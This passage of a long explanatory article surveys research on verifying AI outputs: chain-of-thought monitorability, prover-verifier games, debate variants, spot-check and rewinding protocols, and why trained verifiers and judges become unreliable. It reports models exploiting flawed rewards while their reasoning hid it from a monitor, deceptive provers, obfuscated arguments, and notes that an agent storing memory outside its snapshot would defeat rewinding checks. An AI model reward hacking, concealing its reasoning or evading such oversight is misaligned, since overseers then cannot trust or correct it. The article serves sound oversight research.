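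But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays honest. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with deliberately flawed rewards that depended only on the output. One rewarded exceeding the word limit in the prompt, another rewarded favouring answers by Google's Gemini over equally good ones by Anthropic's Claude, and a third rewarded code that passed some tests but failed others. The models learned to exploit these rewards, and a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases. On the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit while the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it.

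A solver trained on final answers could develop the same problem wherever the labels are wrong or incomplete. Even with good labels, its reasoning may become unreadable, as it did for the prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained without a verifier. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability in two of its large training runs, but longer runs might still cause one.

Developers may have options besides leaving the reasoning alone or training it to please a judge. Yan and Hewitt had a language model describe what the flawed reward was really for, then put that description in the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, because the models began to mention the real goal in their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains the reasoning directly, rewarding it for how much it reveals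 about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. A penalty discourages the model from giving words private meanings. The method restored much of the monitorability that other training had damaged, and also improved it in models that had no such damage.

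## Games with more messages or more provers

In the games described so far, the prover sends one text and the verifier judges it. The verifier can't ask about a doubtful step or hear from anyone who disagrees with the prover. It also can't use the coin test from Goldwasser and colleagues, because a text written in advance can't respond to a later coin toss.

Two rival provers have a reason to expose each other's errors. Even two provers on the same side are useful if they can't talk to each other, because the verifier can ask both the same question and check whether their answers match, much as police interview suspects in separate rooms.

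### One framework for many protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day treat all these arrangements as versions of a single game, whose rules fix who may send messages to whom and when. The verifier's goal is to reach the right verdict, which it can't do alone, so it must rely on provers that can find the answer but have different goals from its own. They compare protocols by which problems each could solve if every player played perfectly.

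| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message (Anil and colleagues) | 1 | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, competing | One message, then a verdict | MA |
| Debate | 2, competing | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof (nip) | 1 | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version (mnip) | 2, on the same side | Many messages | NEXP |

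NP contains the problems where a yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check, such as subset sum. MA also lets the verifier toss coins and make occasional errors. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps a very long time, such as whether a player can force a win in many board games. In NEXP, a proof may be far too long for the verifier to read. The game that Kirchner and colleagues played with language models belongs in the first row because their verifier also reads one message and gives its verdict.

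The single-message game has a further weakness. A valid proof system need not be one of its equilibria, as the counterexample with the 5/8 error rate showed, and Hammond and Adam-Day show that an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system either. In their own one-prover protocol, nip, the verifier and prover take turns, and each is scored on the worst case. Write $e_1$ for the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and $e_0$ for its highest error rate on any false one:

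$$L_{\text{verifier}} = e_1 + e_0 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{prover}} = e_1 - e_0$$

The prover's loss falls when the verifier accepts a claim, whether the claim is true or false. A proof system is valid if the limits on its two error rates add up to less than 1 and the limit on $e_0$ holds against every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a problem has any valid proof system, its valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of nip with the verifier leading.

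They prove a similar result for mnip, where the two provers can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. Other variants add players so that the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except the answer, which might stop someone from copying a model by questioning it.

Training for the worst case is hard because the models see only a limited set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day work out conditions under which a low average error on those examples also keeps the worst-case error low. They also suggest adding an adversary that searches for claims the verifier gets wrong. Their experiments use simpler training than the theory calls for.

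### Graphs and computer programs

In both experiments, Hammond and Adam-Day trained the provers and verifiers in the game. The smaller experiment used graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. The researchers generated 10,000 graphs with about ten points each, chosen to limit the accuracy the verifier could reach alone.

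With nip, verifiers learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. The single-message game, debate and mnip brought no improvement, so mnip, the most powerful protocol in theory, did no better here than the weakest. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute these results to the task, which the verifier can solve easily by asking questions. It picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for a matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask questions in the single-message game, and this method is harder to learn with two provers. The size of the verifier also mattered. Verifiers that couldn't solve the problem alone gained the most from a trained prover, compared with one that sent random messages.

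The second experiment used language models, with GPT-4o as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program matched its description. The programs came from a collection of coding problems with human-written solutions. For each problem, the researchers took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in one. The typical bug changed only seven characters. The altered program still had to run as valid Python and fail at least one test.

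Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models by expert iteration, in which the models play the game and then train only on the transcripts where the verifier was right. After eight rounds, every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, with the largest gains, around 11%, for nip and mnip. To estimate the worst case, they ran the game ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Mnip did best on this measure.

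But the baseline was weaker than it should have been. The lone verifier and the verifier in debate both began by rejecting too many programs. Since expert iteration keeps only correct verdicts, their training data contained too few acceptances, which made this bias worse. When the researchers substituted the true verdict in some of the transcripts, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose substantially, while the protocols' averages rose or fell only slightly. Part of the original 11% therefore reflects a fault in how the baseline was trained. The same change improved the worst case for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. The ranking of the protocols thus depends on the training method as well as the rules of the game.

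### An estimator in place of an opponent

A long debate can reduce a complicated question to a simple one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a large change to a program. A reviewing model objects that a function returns the wrong value, and the coding model defends it step by step, until they disagree only about which version of a library the company is running. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

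Debate fails if nobody knows where the mistake is. For example, if a model puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, the function probably has many bugs, but neither the model nor an equally able opponent can say where they are. A dishonest debater can similarly split a false claim into many subclaims, and the opponent has to pick one to attack without knowing which is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

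Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's job. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a round like this:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a human judge can decide the claim directly.

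In each round, the judge also checks whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the one it gave the claim above them. The prover gains if the subclaim probabilities are wrong in the direction it named and loses otherwise, and the estimator gets the opposite reward. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so one late win outweighs all the earlier losses.

An honest prover can use this to catch a dishonest estimator. If the estimator starts with a false probability, either it has to give a true one later or the judge supplies the truth at the end. The inconsistency appears at that point, and the prover collects the largest reward so far. A prover that lies by obfuscation can detect that there is a mistake but can't locate it, so it can't tell which of the estimator's doubts are misplaced. Its guesses are no better than chance, and its expected reward is close to zero.

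The honest prover can rely on this only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three independent pieces of evidence are sound. If each is 90% likely to be sound, the claim is 97% likely to hold. In a proof with 20 steps that must all be right, however, 99% confidence in each step leaves only 82% for the whole. Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem, points out in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the stability condition excludes such proofs. Even the short solution to the problem about Shawna's father is an argument of this kind, since one wrong step makes it fail.

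Stability also requires the stakes to grow each round. To keep errors of up to 5 percentage points from flipping the main claim, the stakes have to grow at least twentyfold per round, which makes them at least 400 times as high in the third round as in the first.

An honest prover with only an unstable argument will lose, so the protocol rejects some true claims. The protection against false claims doesn't need stability, but it holds only on average over many questions and requires an estimator roughly as capable as the prover. Irving says in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could find arguments the estimator can't answer. The human judge, not the estimator, therefore corresponds to the weak verifier in other games.

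The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Its definition of stability now uses each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given other subclaims. Neither version includes an experiment.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in this game on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the human judge and settled each final subclaim by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the judge's labels after every batch of debates, and the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

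Training had little effect. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter prover, the subclaims stray from the claims they should support, and the estimator gives nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though the passage is in its input.

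Guan and Hou call the failure structural. They think the rules may make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium, but ordinary training doesn't lead the models to that equilibrium. They also list small models, shallow debates and a noisy judge as likely contributors, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A prover that hardly changes in training hasn't responded to its incentives, good or bad, but this is hard to reconcile with the abstract's report that the agents came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws, so they didn't test the protection against obfuscation either. They sensibly suggest making sure the judge's labels are reliable, then training the estimator alone before letting the prover adapt to it.

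Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers on a subject support it, and the prover says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the prover has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the supposedly supportive two thirds has at least this chance of hitting a false report:

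$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14$$

If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could decide the outcome, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the prover then loses.

The dispute can go down several levels, because whether a paper is sound may itself depend on other evidence. With three levels and a chance of 1/4 at each, one run has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 190 runs have a 95% chance. Checking everything, with 99 subclaims at each level, would take about 970,000 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, for every question and not just on average. They expect such a game to be easier to train than one where the best strategy depends on the opponent, but they trained no models.

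### Spot checks on a single prover

Debate needs two models of similar ability, one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt this assumption and return to a single prover. Classical theory has powerful protocols for one prover, but they require a complete mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Chen and colleagues therefore model a task as a computation that sometimes asks a person a question or looks something up in a database.

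No efficient protocol can exist for every such computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues mostly study *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. Their cheapest protocol for these works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer.
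2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which stops it from changing the record later.
3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the person or database.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers must be wrong. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, checking 40 answers misses every wrong one at most 13% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers the risk further. These figures are the same whether the computation uses a thousand human judgements or a million.

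One of Chen and colleagues' motivating examples, a model that drafts a long legal contract, fits this condition poorly because every passage has to be right. If one passage in 10,000 is wrong, 40 random checks have a 0.4% chance of finding it. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless mistakes but not with a bias that all of those people share.

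The cryptographic fingerprint is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography, which rests on unproven assumptions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which a verifier can do to an AI model but not to a human witness. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state, asks about one entry in the record, restores the snapshot and asks about another. The prover then has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

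To do this, the verifier must control the machine that the prover runs on, and the prover must have no memory outside the snapshot. The guarantee would not hold if an agent could leave itself a note in a file or on a website.

Guan and colleagues measured how much work the verification takes on a toy problem with images of handwritten digits. A small classifier, which guesses the digit from six visible pixels, stood in for the human judge. The computation was a majority vote of its guesses on different sets of six pixels, from 256 sets up to about 67 million. At every size, the verifier needed about 76 guesses to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to roughly one in a trillion. The number stays constant because about 31% of the guesses would have to change to flip the vote, so each check on a false result has at least that chance of exposing it.

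Once there were about seven million guesses, the verifier took less computing time than running the whole computation, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. These times come from a setting where looking up a guess takes almost no time. If a person had to supply every answer, asking fewer questions would matter far more.

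The toy problem doesn't need a prover, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, because the verifier could estimate a majority vote by sampling a similar number of guesses itself. They also chose images whose votes were not close, and did not count the resources needed to save and restore a model. They did not train or prompt a language model. Both single-prover methods also assume that the verifier knows all the steps of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry them out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write down the steps, as is usually the case when someone asks a model for a business plan.

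### Deciding when to answer

The protocol in *Trust but Verify* needs no recipe but has no formal guarantee. It uses existing language models, with prompting alone, to decide when a system should answer and when it should abstain. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim it finds weakest. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The system gives the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

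On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the results depended heavily on the pair of models:

| Prover and verifier | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| The same pair, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
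| Sonnet 4.6 alone, eight samples that all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

Accuracy on the accepted answers isn't enough to evaluate a verifier, because it leaves out the correct answers that the verifier withholds. The Gemini pair's verifier withheld 43% of the answers, and about nine in ten of those were right.

The last row is a demanding baseline in which Sonnet gets the same question eight times and the method gives an answer only when all eight answers agree. It was more accurate and answered more questions than the dialogue with at least one challenge. The dialogue needed fewer model calls, about six instead of eight, or about three without the compulsory challenge. The two methods also make different mistakes. They agreed on 54% of the questions, and on those the answers were 96.3% accurate.

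Zhang and colleagues draw on the same project's records but report different figures for Sonnet and Haiku, with 93.5% accuracy on the 55% of questions answered. Their figures for the GPT and Gemini pairs match the table. The discrepancy for Sonnet and Haiku makes that result less certain than its reported precision suggests.

On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's approval stopped being useful. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a change, but only 25% of the right ones. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59% of the answers Gemini accepted were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. In mathematics, the figures were 77% and 28%.

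Calculating the gap between accepted and rejected answers requires an answer key, as Zhang and colleagues note, although *Trust but Verify* presents the collapse with Haiku as a warning sign that needs none. A user with a new set of questions would see Haiku accept some answers and reject others, and couldn't tell from the verdicts that they had become worthless. The protocol also assumes that the prover defends the answer it really thinks best.

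For human verifiers, Zhang and colleagues work out how many questions a person should ask. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a properly executed check passes a false claim, $c$ the lowest chance that the person executes it properly, and $a$ the lowest chance that an honest model responds adequately. If these limits are the same for each of $n$ checks, and the person accepts only if every check passes, then

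$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le \big(1-c(1-q)\big)^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge (ac)^n$$

Both expressions shrink as $n$ grows. More checks give better protection against false claims, but each one is another chance for someone's mistake to make a true claim fail. A person with a fixed amount of time also has less time for each check, which lowers $c$.

Several small checks can still be more reliable than one large check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of verifying the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. A person who multiplies the matrices in full will catch any error unless they slip, which happens 6.2% of the time in the example, so their chance of accepting a false claim is at most 6.2%. They can instead multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results, which is much less work but can let a wrong product pass half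 the time. With five of these checks, each done properly about 99% of the time, the chance of accepting a false claim falls to at most 3.3%, and a true claim still has at least a 91% chance of acceptance.

For the conference schedule with 20 requirements, however, going through the whole list once is quicker than checking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%.

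The reliabilities in the matrix example are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues simulated the dialogue only with language models and left measuring how reliably people carry out such checks to future studies.

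## What makes a verifier unreliable, and the remedies tried

More checks help only if each one tests whether the solution is right. A trained verifier may respond instead to something that correlated with wrong answers in its training data, such as the deceptive prover's writing style.

### Recognising the author instead of the error

Kirchner and colleagues explain how a verifier can learn to recognize the prover's role instead of checking the mathematics. In every round after the first, part of the verifier's training data comes from provers that are mostly right in the helpful role and mostly wrong in the deceptive one. Suppose the helpful prover is right 90% of the time and the deceptive prover is wrong 95% of the time. A verifier that judged solutions by role alone would be correct on 92.5% of an equal mixture. If the two roles' solutions differ noticeably in style, recognizing the role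 is much easier to learn than finding errors.

Such a verifier would be useless in practice. Users get all their solutions from the helpful prover, so the verifier would accept them all, including the incorrect ones. An attacker could also fool it by copying the helpful prover's style.

To measure how different the styles were, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model, which they call a discriminator, to guess whether each solution came from the helpful or the deceptive prover. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training and scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random solution from the helpful prover above a random one from the deceptive prover. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect discriminator scores 1.

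With the signed relative reward, the AUC rose to nearly 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, the AUC stayed high throughout training, which fits that version's unsteady progress. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once the styles are completely separate, further solutions do little to make the next verifier robust.

This evidence is indirect, because the discriminator shows only that a verifier could have relied on style, not that it did. A discriminator that small might also miss stylistic cues that a larger verifier could detect. The best-of-$n$ test is more reassuring because all its solutions come from the helpful prover. A verifier that only recognised the provers' roles could do no better than chance on this test, but in the main version of the game later verifiers chose better than earlier ones.

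Another possible remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this method to worked solutions by experts, who may be people or stronger models. A critic learns to score reasoning, and a language model trains to raise its score. The two take turns, much as the verifier and prover do, but neither has a deceptive role.

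The obvious way to train the critic is to count everything by the expert as good and everything by the model as bad. But that teaches the critic to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore put both styles on both sides:

| | In the expert's style | In the model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as good | The expert's solutions | Solutions with the same answer as the expert's |
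| Counted as bad | The expert's solutions with errors inserted | Solutions with a different answer |

Style alone is now a much weaker predictor of the label, so the critic benefits more from checking the content. The labels are deliberately rough. A solution with the right answer may still contain bad reasoning, and a mostly sound solution with one error is labeled bad throughout.

Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward: one scored only the end of a solution, one scored points at regular intervals, and one scored every token (a word or part of a word). When the best version was chosen for each combination of model and dataset, training on the learned reward beat plain imitation of the expert in seven of nine combinations. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy with the learned reward and 70.1% with imitation. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 solutions raised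 accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much mixing styles contributed.

The same idea could work in the prover-verifier game. Kirchner and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions within each round. A developer could also balance them within each role, using the helpful prover's mistakes and the deceptive prover's accidental right answers. Those right answers become scarce late in a round, when the deceptive prover is almost always wrong. Inserting errors into the helpful prover's correct solutions would provide plenty of wrong solutions in its style, but the inserted errors could share a recognizable pattern. If every one changed a single digit, for example, the verifier might learn to check only the digits.

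### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Even a verifier that reads the mathematics can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. For example, the solution that gives the age of Shawna's father as 75 multiplies by the wrong number. A verifier could reject it by wrongly judging that 5 × 15 isn't 75 and still get full credit, because the label records only that the final answer is wrong. The same arithmetic error could make it reject a correct solution to another problem.

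Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets that can expose this. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, among other subjects. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the place or nature of an error. A model must identify whether a solution is flawed and, if so, describe the flaw. Another model then checks whether the description matches the expert's.

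The table gives the best model's result on each task. The verdict results are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct solutions the model recognises with how often it is right when it calls a solution correct. The other results are percentages of flawed solutions, so the two columns of model results aren't directly comparable.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Flaw identified | Comparison for identifying the flaw |
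|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5%, OpenAI's o3 with the correct solution to hand |
| University-level theorems | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5%, o3 with the correct solution to hand |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6%, human expert |
| Such arguments with a right verdict but wrong reasons | – | 40.1% | 26.4%, human expert |

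On the same science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. Testing only the verdicts would have made the three models look about equally good as verifiers.

The last row comes closest to a weakness of the game itself, which counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Models and people both did badly on such arguments, but the human expert's low score also suggests that programmers often disagree about what is wrong with them. The location of an error can also be ambiguous. Even when shown both the correct and the flawed solution, o3 named a different first error from the author's in about a fifth of the science problems.

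Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them already matched or beat individual experts on several datasets. The datasets are still useful for testing small verifiers, but experts wrote some of the flaws in them, and models not trained to deceive wrote others. A prover trained for thousands of steps against a verifier may make quite different errors.

### Planting one wrong step

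Located errors can also serve as training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *SPC*, a 2025 paper whose title stands for Self-Play Critic, shrink the game from a whole solution to a single step. A generator plants an error and a critic has to find it:

1. A language model, the solver, writes a correct solution, and the researchers pick one of its steps at random.
2. The generator rewrites the step with an error in it. In one example, the correct step converts the binary number 1011001 into 1121 in base 4, and the generator writes 11121.
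3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the altered step. It writes a critique and says whether the step is correct.
5. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the payoffs are the other way round.

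The critic also judges unaltered steps, since otherwise it could win by rejecting everything. The generator loses if its altered step fails the test with the solver, so it can't win by making harmless changes that the critic is right to accept. After one round of training, 12.1% of the generator's steps passed the test when the researchers left those failures out of its training, compared with 25.4% when they included them.

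Both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with some initial training for their roles. Chen and colleagues tested the critic on steps that people had marked as right or wrong in three collections. On ProcessBench, its average accuracy rose from 70.8% before the game to 77.7% after two rounds. For the other two, they report correct and wrong steps separately:

| Collection | Steps | Before the game | After two rounds |
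|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K | Wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench | Correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench | Wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 52.8% |

The critic's average improved on both collections, mostly because it rejected fewer correct steps. But on DeltaBench it missed 36% of the errors before the game and 47% afterwards, and for oversight a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm.

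The style problem might explain part of the result on DeltaBench. The critic trains on correct steps by solvers and wrong steps by the generator, so it could learn to recognise the generator's writing. The errors in DeltaBench come from long reasoning by other models. But the critic had trained only on short reasoning, which could also explain the errors it missed. Its gains on the other two collections suggest that it also learned something about errors.

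The critic also needs a well-matched opponent. After one round, the generator fooled the newly trained critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on their games lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then had the generator play the previous critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Adding those games to the training data instead raised the final critic's accuracy to 77.7%. In the game with whole solutions, a mismatch like this should appear only in late rounds, when the deceptive prover can no longer keep up with the verifier.

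A critic that judges single steps can help while a solution is in progress, because the solver can redo a rejected step before building on it. With up to five retries per step, Qwen2.5-32B went from 78.0% to 83.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. A smaller reasoning model solved 53.8% of the harder AIME 2024 problems without the critic and 52.6% with it.

Chen and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid marking steps by hand. The game itself doesn't need hand-marked steps, but both players first learned their roles from PRM800K, whose steps people had marked. The test with the solver also requires the right final answer. The critic has to judge a particular step, so it can't blame the wrong one, but its reward depends only on its verdict. A critique that rejects the step for a mistaken reason therefore gets the same reward as one that gives the right reason.

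### Proposing errors and checking them

In a real proof, nobody tells the verifier which step to examine. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, divide the work between two parts of a system called OSVerify, both of which can run on the same language model:

- The *proposer* looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. It can always see the complete proof.
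- The *validator* takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts is the error's score.

The system rejects a proof if any suspected error scores above a threshold. This relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. On research-level proofs, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged suspected errors.

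Nie and colleagues consider mathematicians who face many AI-written proofs, most of them wrong. They limit the share of valid proofs that the system may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. In the game's terms, they set a minimum completeness and try to maximize soundness.

Let $p$ be the share of proofs that are valid, $F$ the share of valid proofs the system rejects, and $T$ the share of invalid proofs it rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, the experts have to read this many proofs on average:

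$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-T)}{p\,(1-F)}$$

Suppose 5% of the proofs are valid and the system wrongly rejects 5% of those valid proofs. On competition problems from Putnam100, taking 16 votes on each whole proof rejected 38.4% of the invalid ones, so experts would read about 13 accepted proofs for each valid one. OSVerify rejected 70.4%, which lowers that number to about 7. OSVerify with a trained validator rejected 89.6%, which lowers it to about 3.

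To train the validator, Nie and colleagues needed to know which suspected errors were serious. In a valid proof, they counted every suspicion as a false alarm. For an invalid proof, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer and asked it five times whether each suspicion was a serious error. They kept the suspicion as a serious error if at least three of the five verdicts confirmed it, and discarded it otherwise. They then used reinforcement learning to train the validator to make the same distinctions without the reference answer.

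The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected by gpt-oss-120b when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones:

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Compared with voting, OSVerify cut the number of invalid proofs left for the experts by 46% on average, or 57% with the trained validator. Almost all of the extra reduction comes from Putnam100, where style may have helped because the valid proofs are official solutions and the invalid ones are by AI models, so authorship again reveals the label. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds, training brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues instead attribute this to the untrained validator already confirming nearly every real error the proposer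 found. The gain on FirstProof-Eval is only about 4 points, but it is better evidence that the training generalises, because the training did not include those research problems.

The test sets are also small. Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that FirstProof-Eval contains 35 valid and 59 invalid proofs. A 5% limit therefore allows the system to reject only one valid proof. Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the same proofs they tested it on, so it might reject more than 5% of valid proofs in other test sets.

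With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in current research. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. Liu reports that 12 rounds of review by other AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found an error in the draft and suggested a fix. These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that other reviews miss, but they don't measure how many errors it fails to find.

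A verifier that checks every step also needs knowledge of the subject. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that treats each step as unproven until it can justify that step. On a hand-picked set of difficult proofs, the agent rejected all the invalid ones, including some with false facts hidden in well-organised arguments. It also failed to verify three valid proofs, because its underlying model lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists take for granted.

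### Judges that age

A verifier can become less reliable without changing, because the models it judges get better. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to the same problem, using solutions from four weaker models that solved between 17% and 26% of a set of Olympiad-style maths problems. They then tested the judges on solutions from five stronger models, which solved between 42% and 50%.

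Combining three base models with three training methods produced nine judges. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell even though the two groups of models came out only months apart and none of the solutions was meant to mislead the judge.

The stronger models' solutions may be harder to judge, or they may just look unfamiliar. Training new judges on these solutions helps separate the two explanations. It raised accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. One judge based on Llama-3.1-8B was 5.5 points less accurate on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models', and retraining raised its accuracy there by 7.0 points. That more than made up the loss, so the cause was probably unfamiliarity. But when the same base model learned by imitating a teacher's correct judgements,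 it lost 4.1 points and retraining recovered only 0.3.

Singh and colleagues also tried training an existing judge further on the newer solutions instead of starting again. For the three judges trained this way, the gap between weaker and stronger models' solutions shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

New questions often reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, a judge was less accurate on questions it had never seen than on new solutions to its training questions, by up to 10.2 points. This happened even though the unseen questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The result casts doubt on whether a verifier can train on problems with known answers and then judge problems without them.

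The prover-verifier game trains a new verifier every round, which keeps the verifier up to date, but only with the prover in that game. If a developer switches to a stronger prover, the verifier needs new solutions to train on, and someone has to know which of them are correct.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

All the training methods so far use known answers at some stage. Fanconi and colleagues compare the model's answer with an expert's, Chen and colleagues need to know whether the solver got the problem right, and Nie and colleagues give a model the reference answer. Kirchner and colleagues expect their game to be less useful in fields where ground truth is too difficult or expensive to collect. For questions without labels, they suggest the verifier could use other signals, such as whether different solutions agree.

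*Peer prediction* is a more careful way to use agreement. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then helps to score them:

1. The expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to give the answer it gave.
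2. The expert reads the answer of another participant, the source, and estimates the same probability again.
3. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability.
4. The participants swap roles until each has been the source for all the others.

In symbols, if $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's, the source earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$
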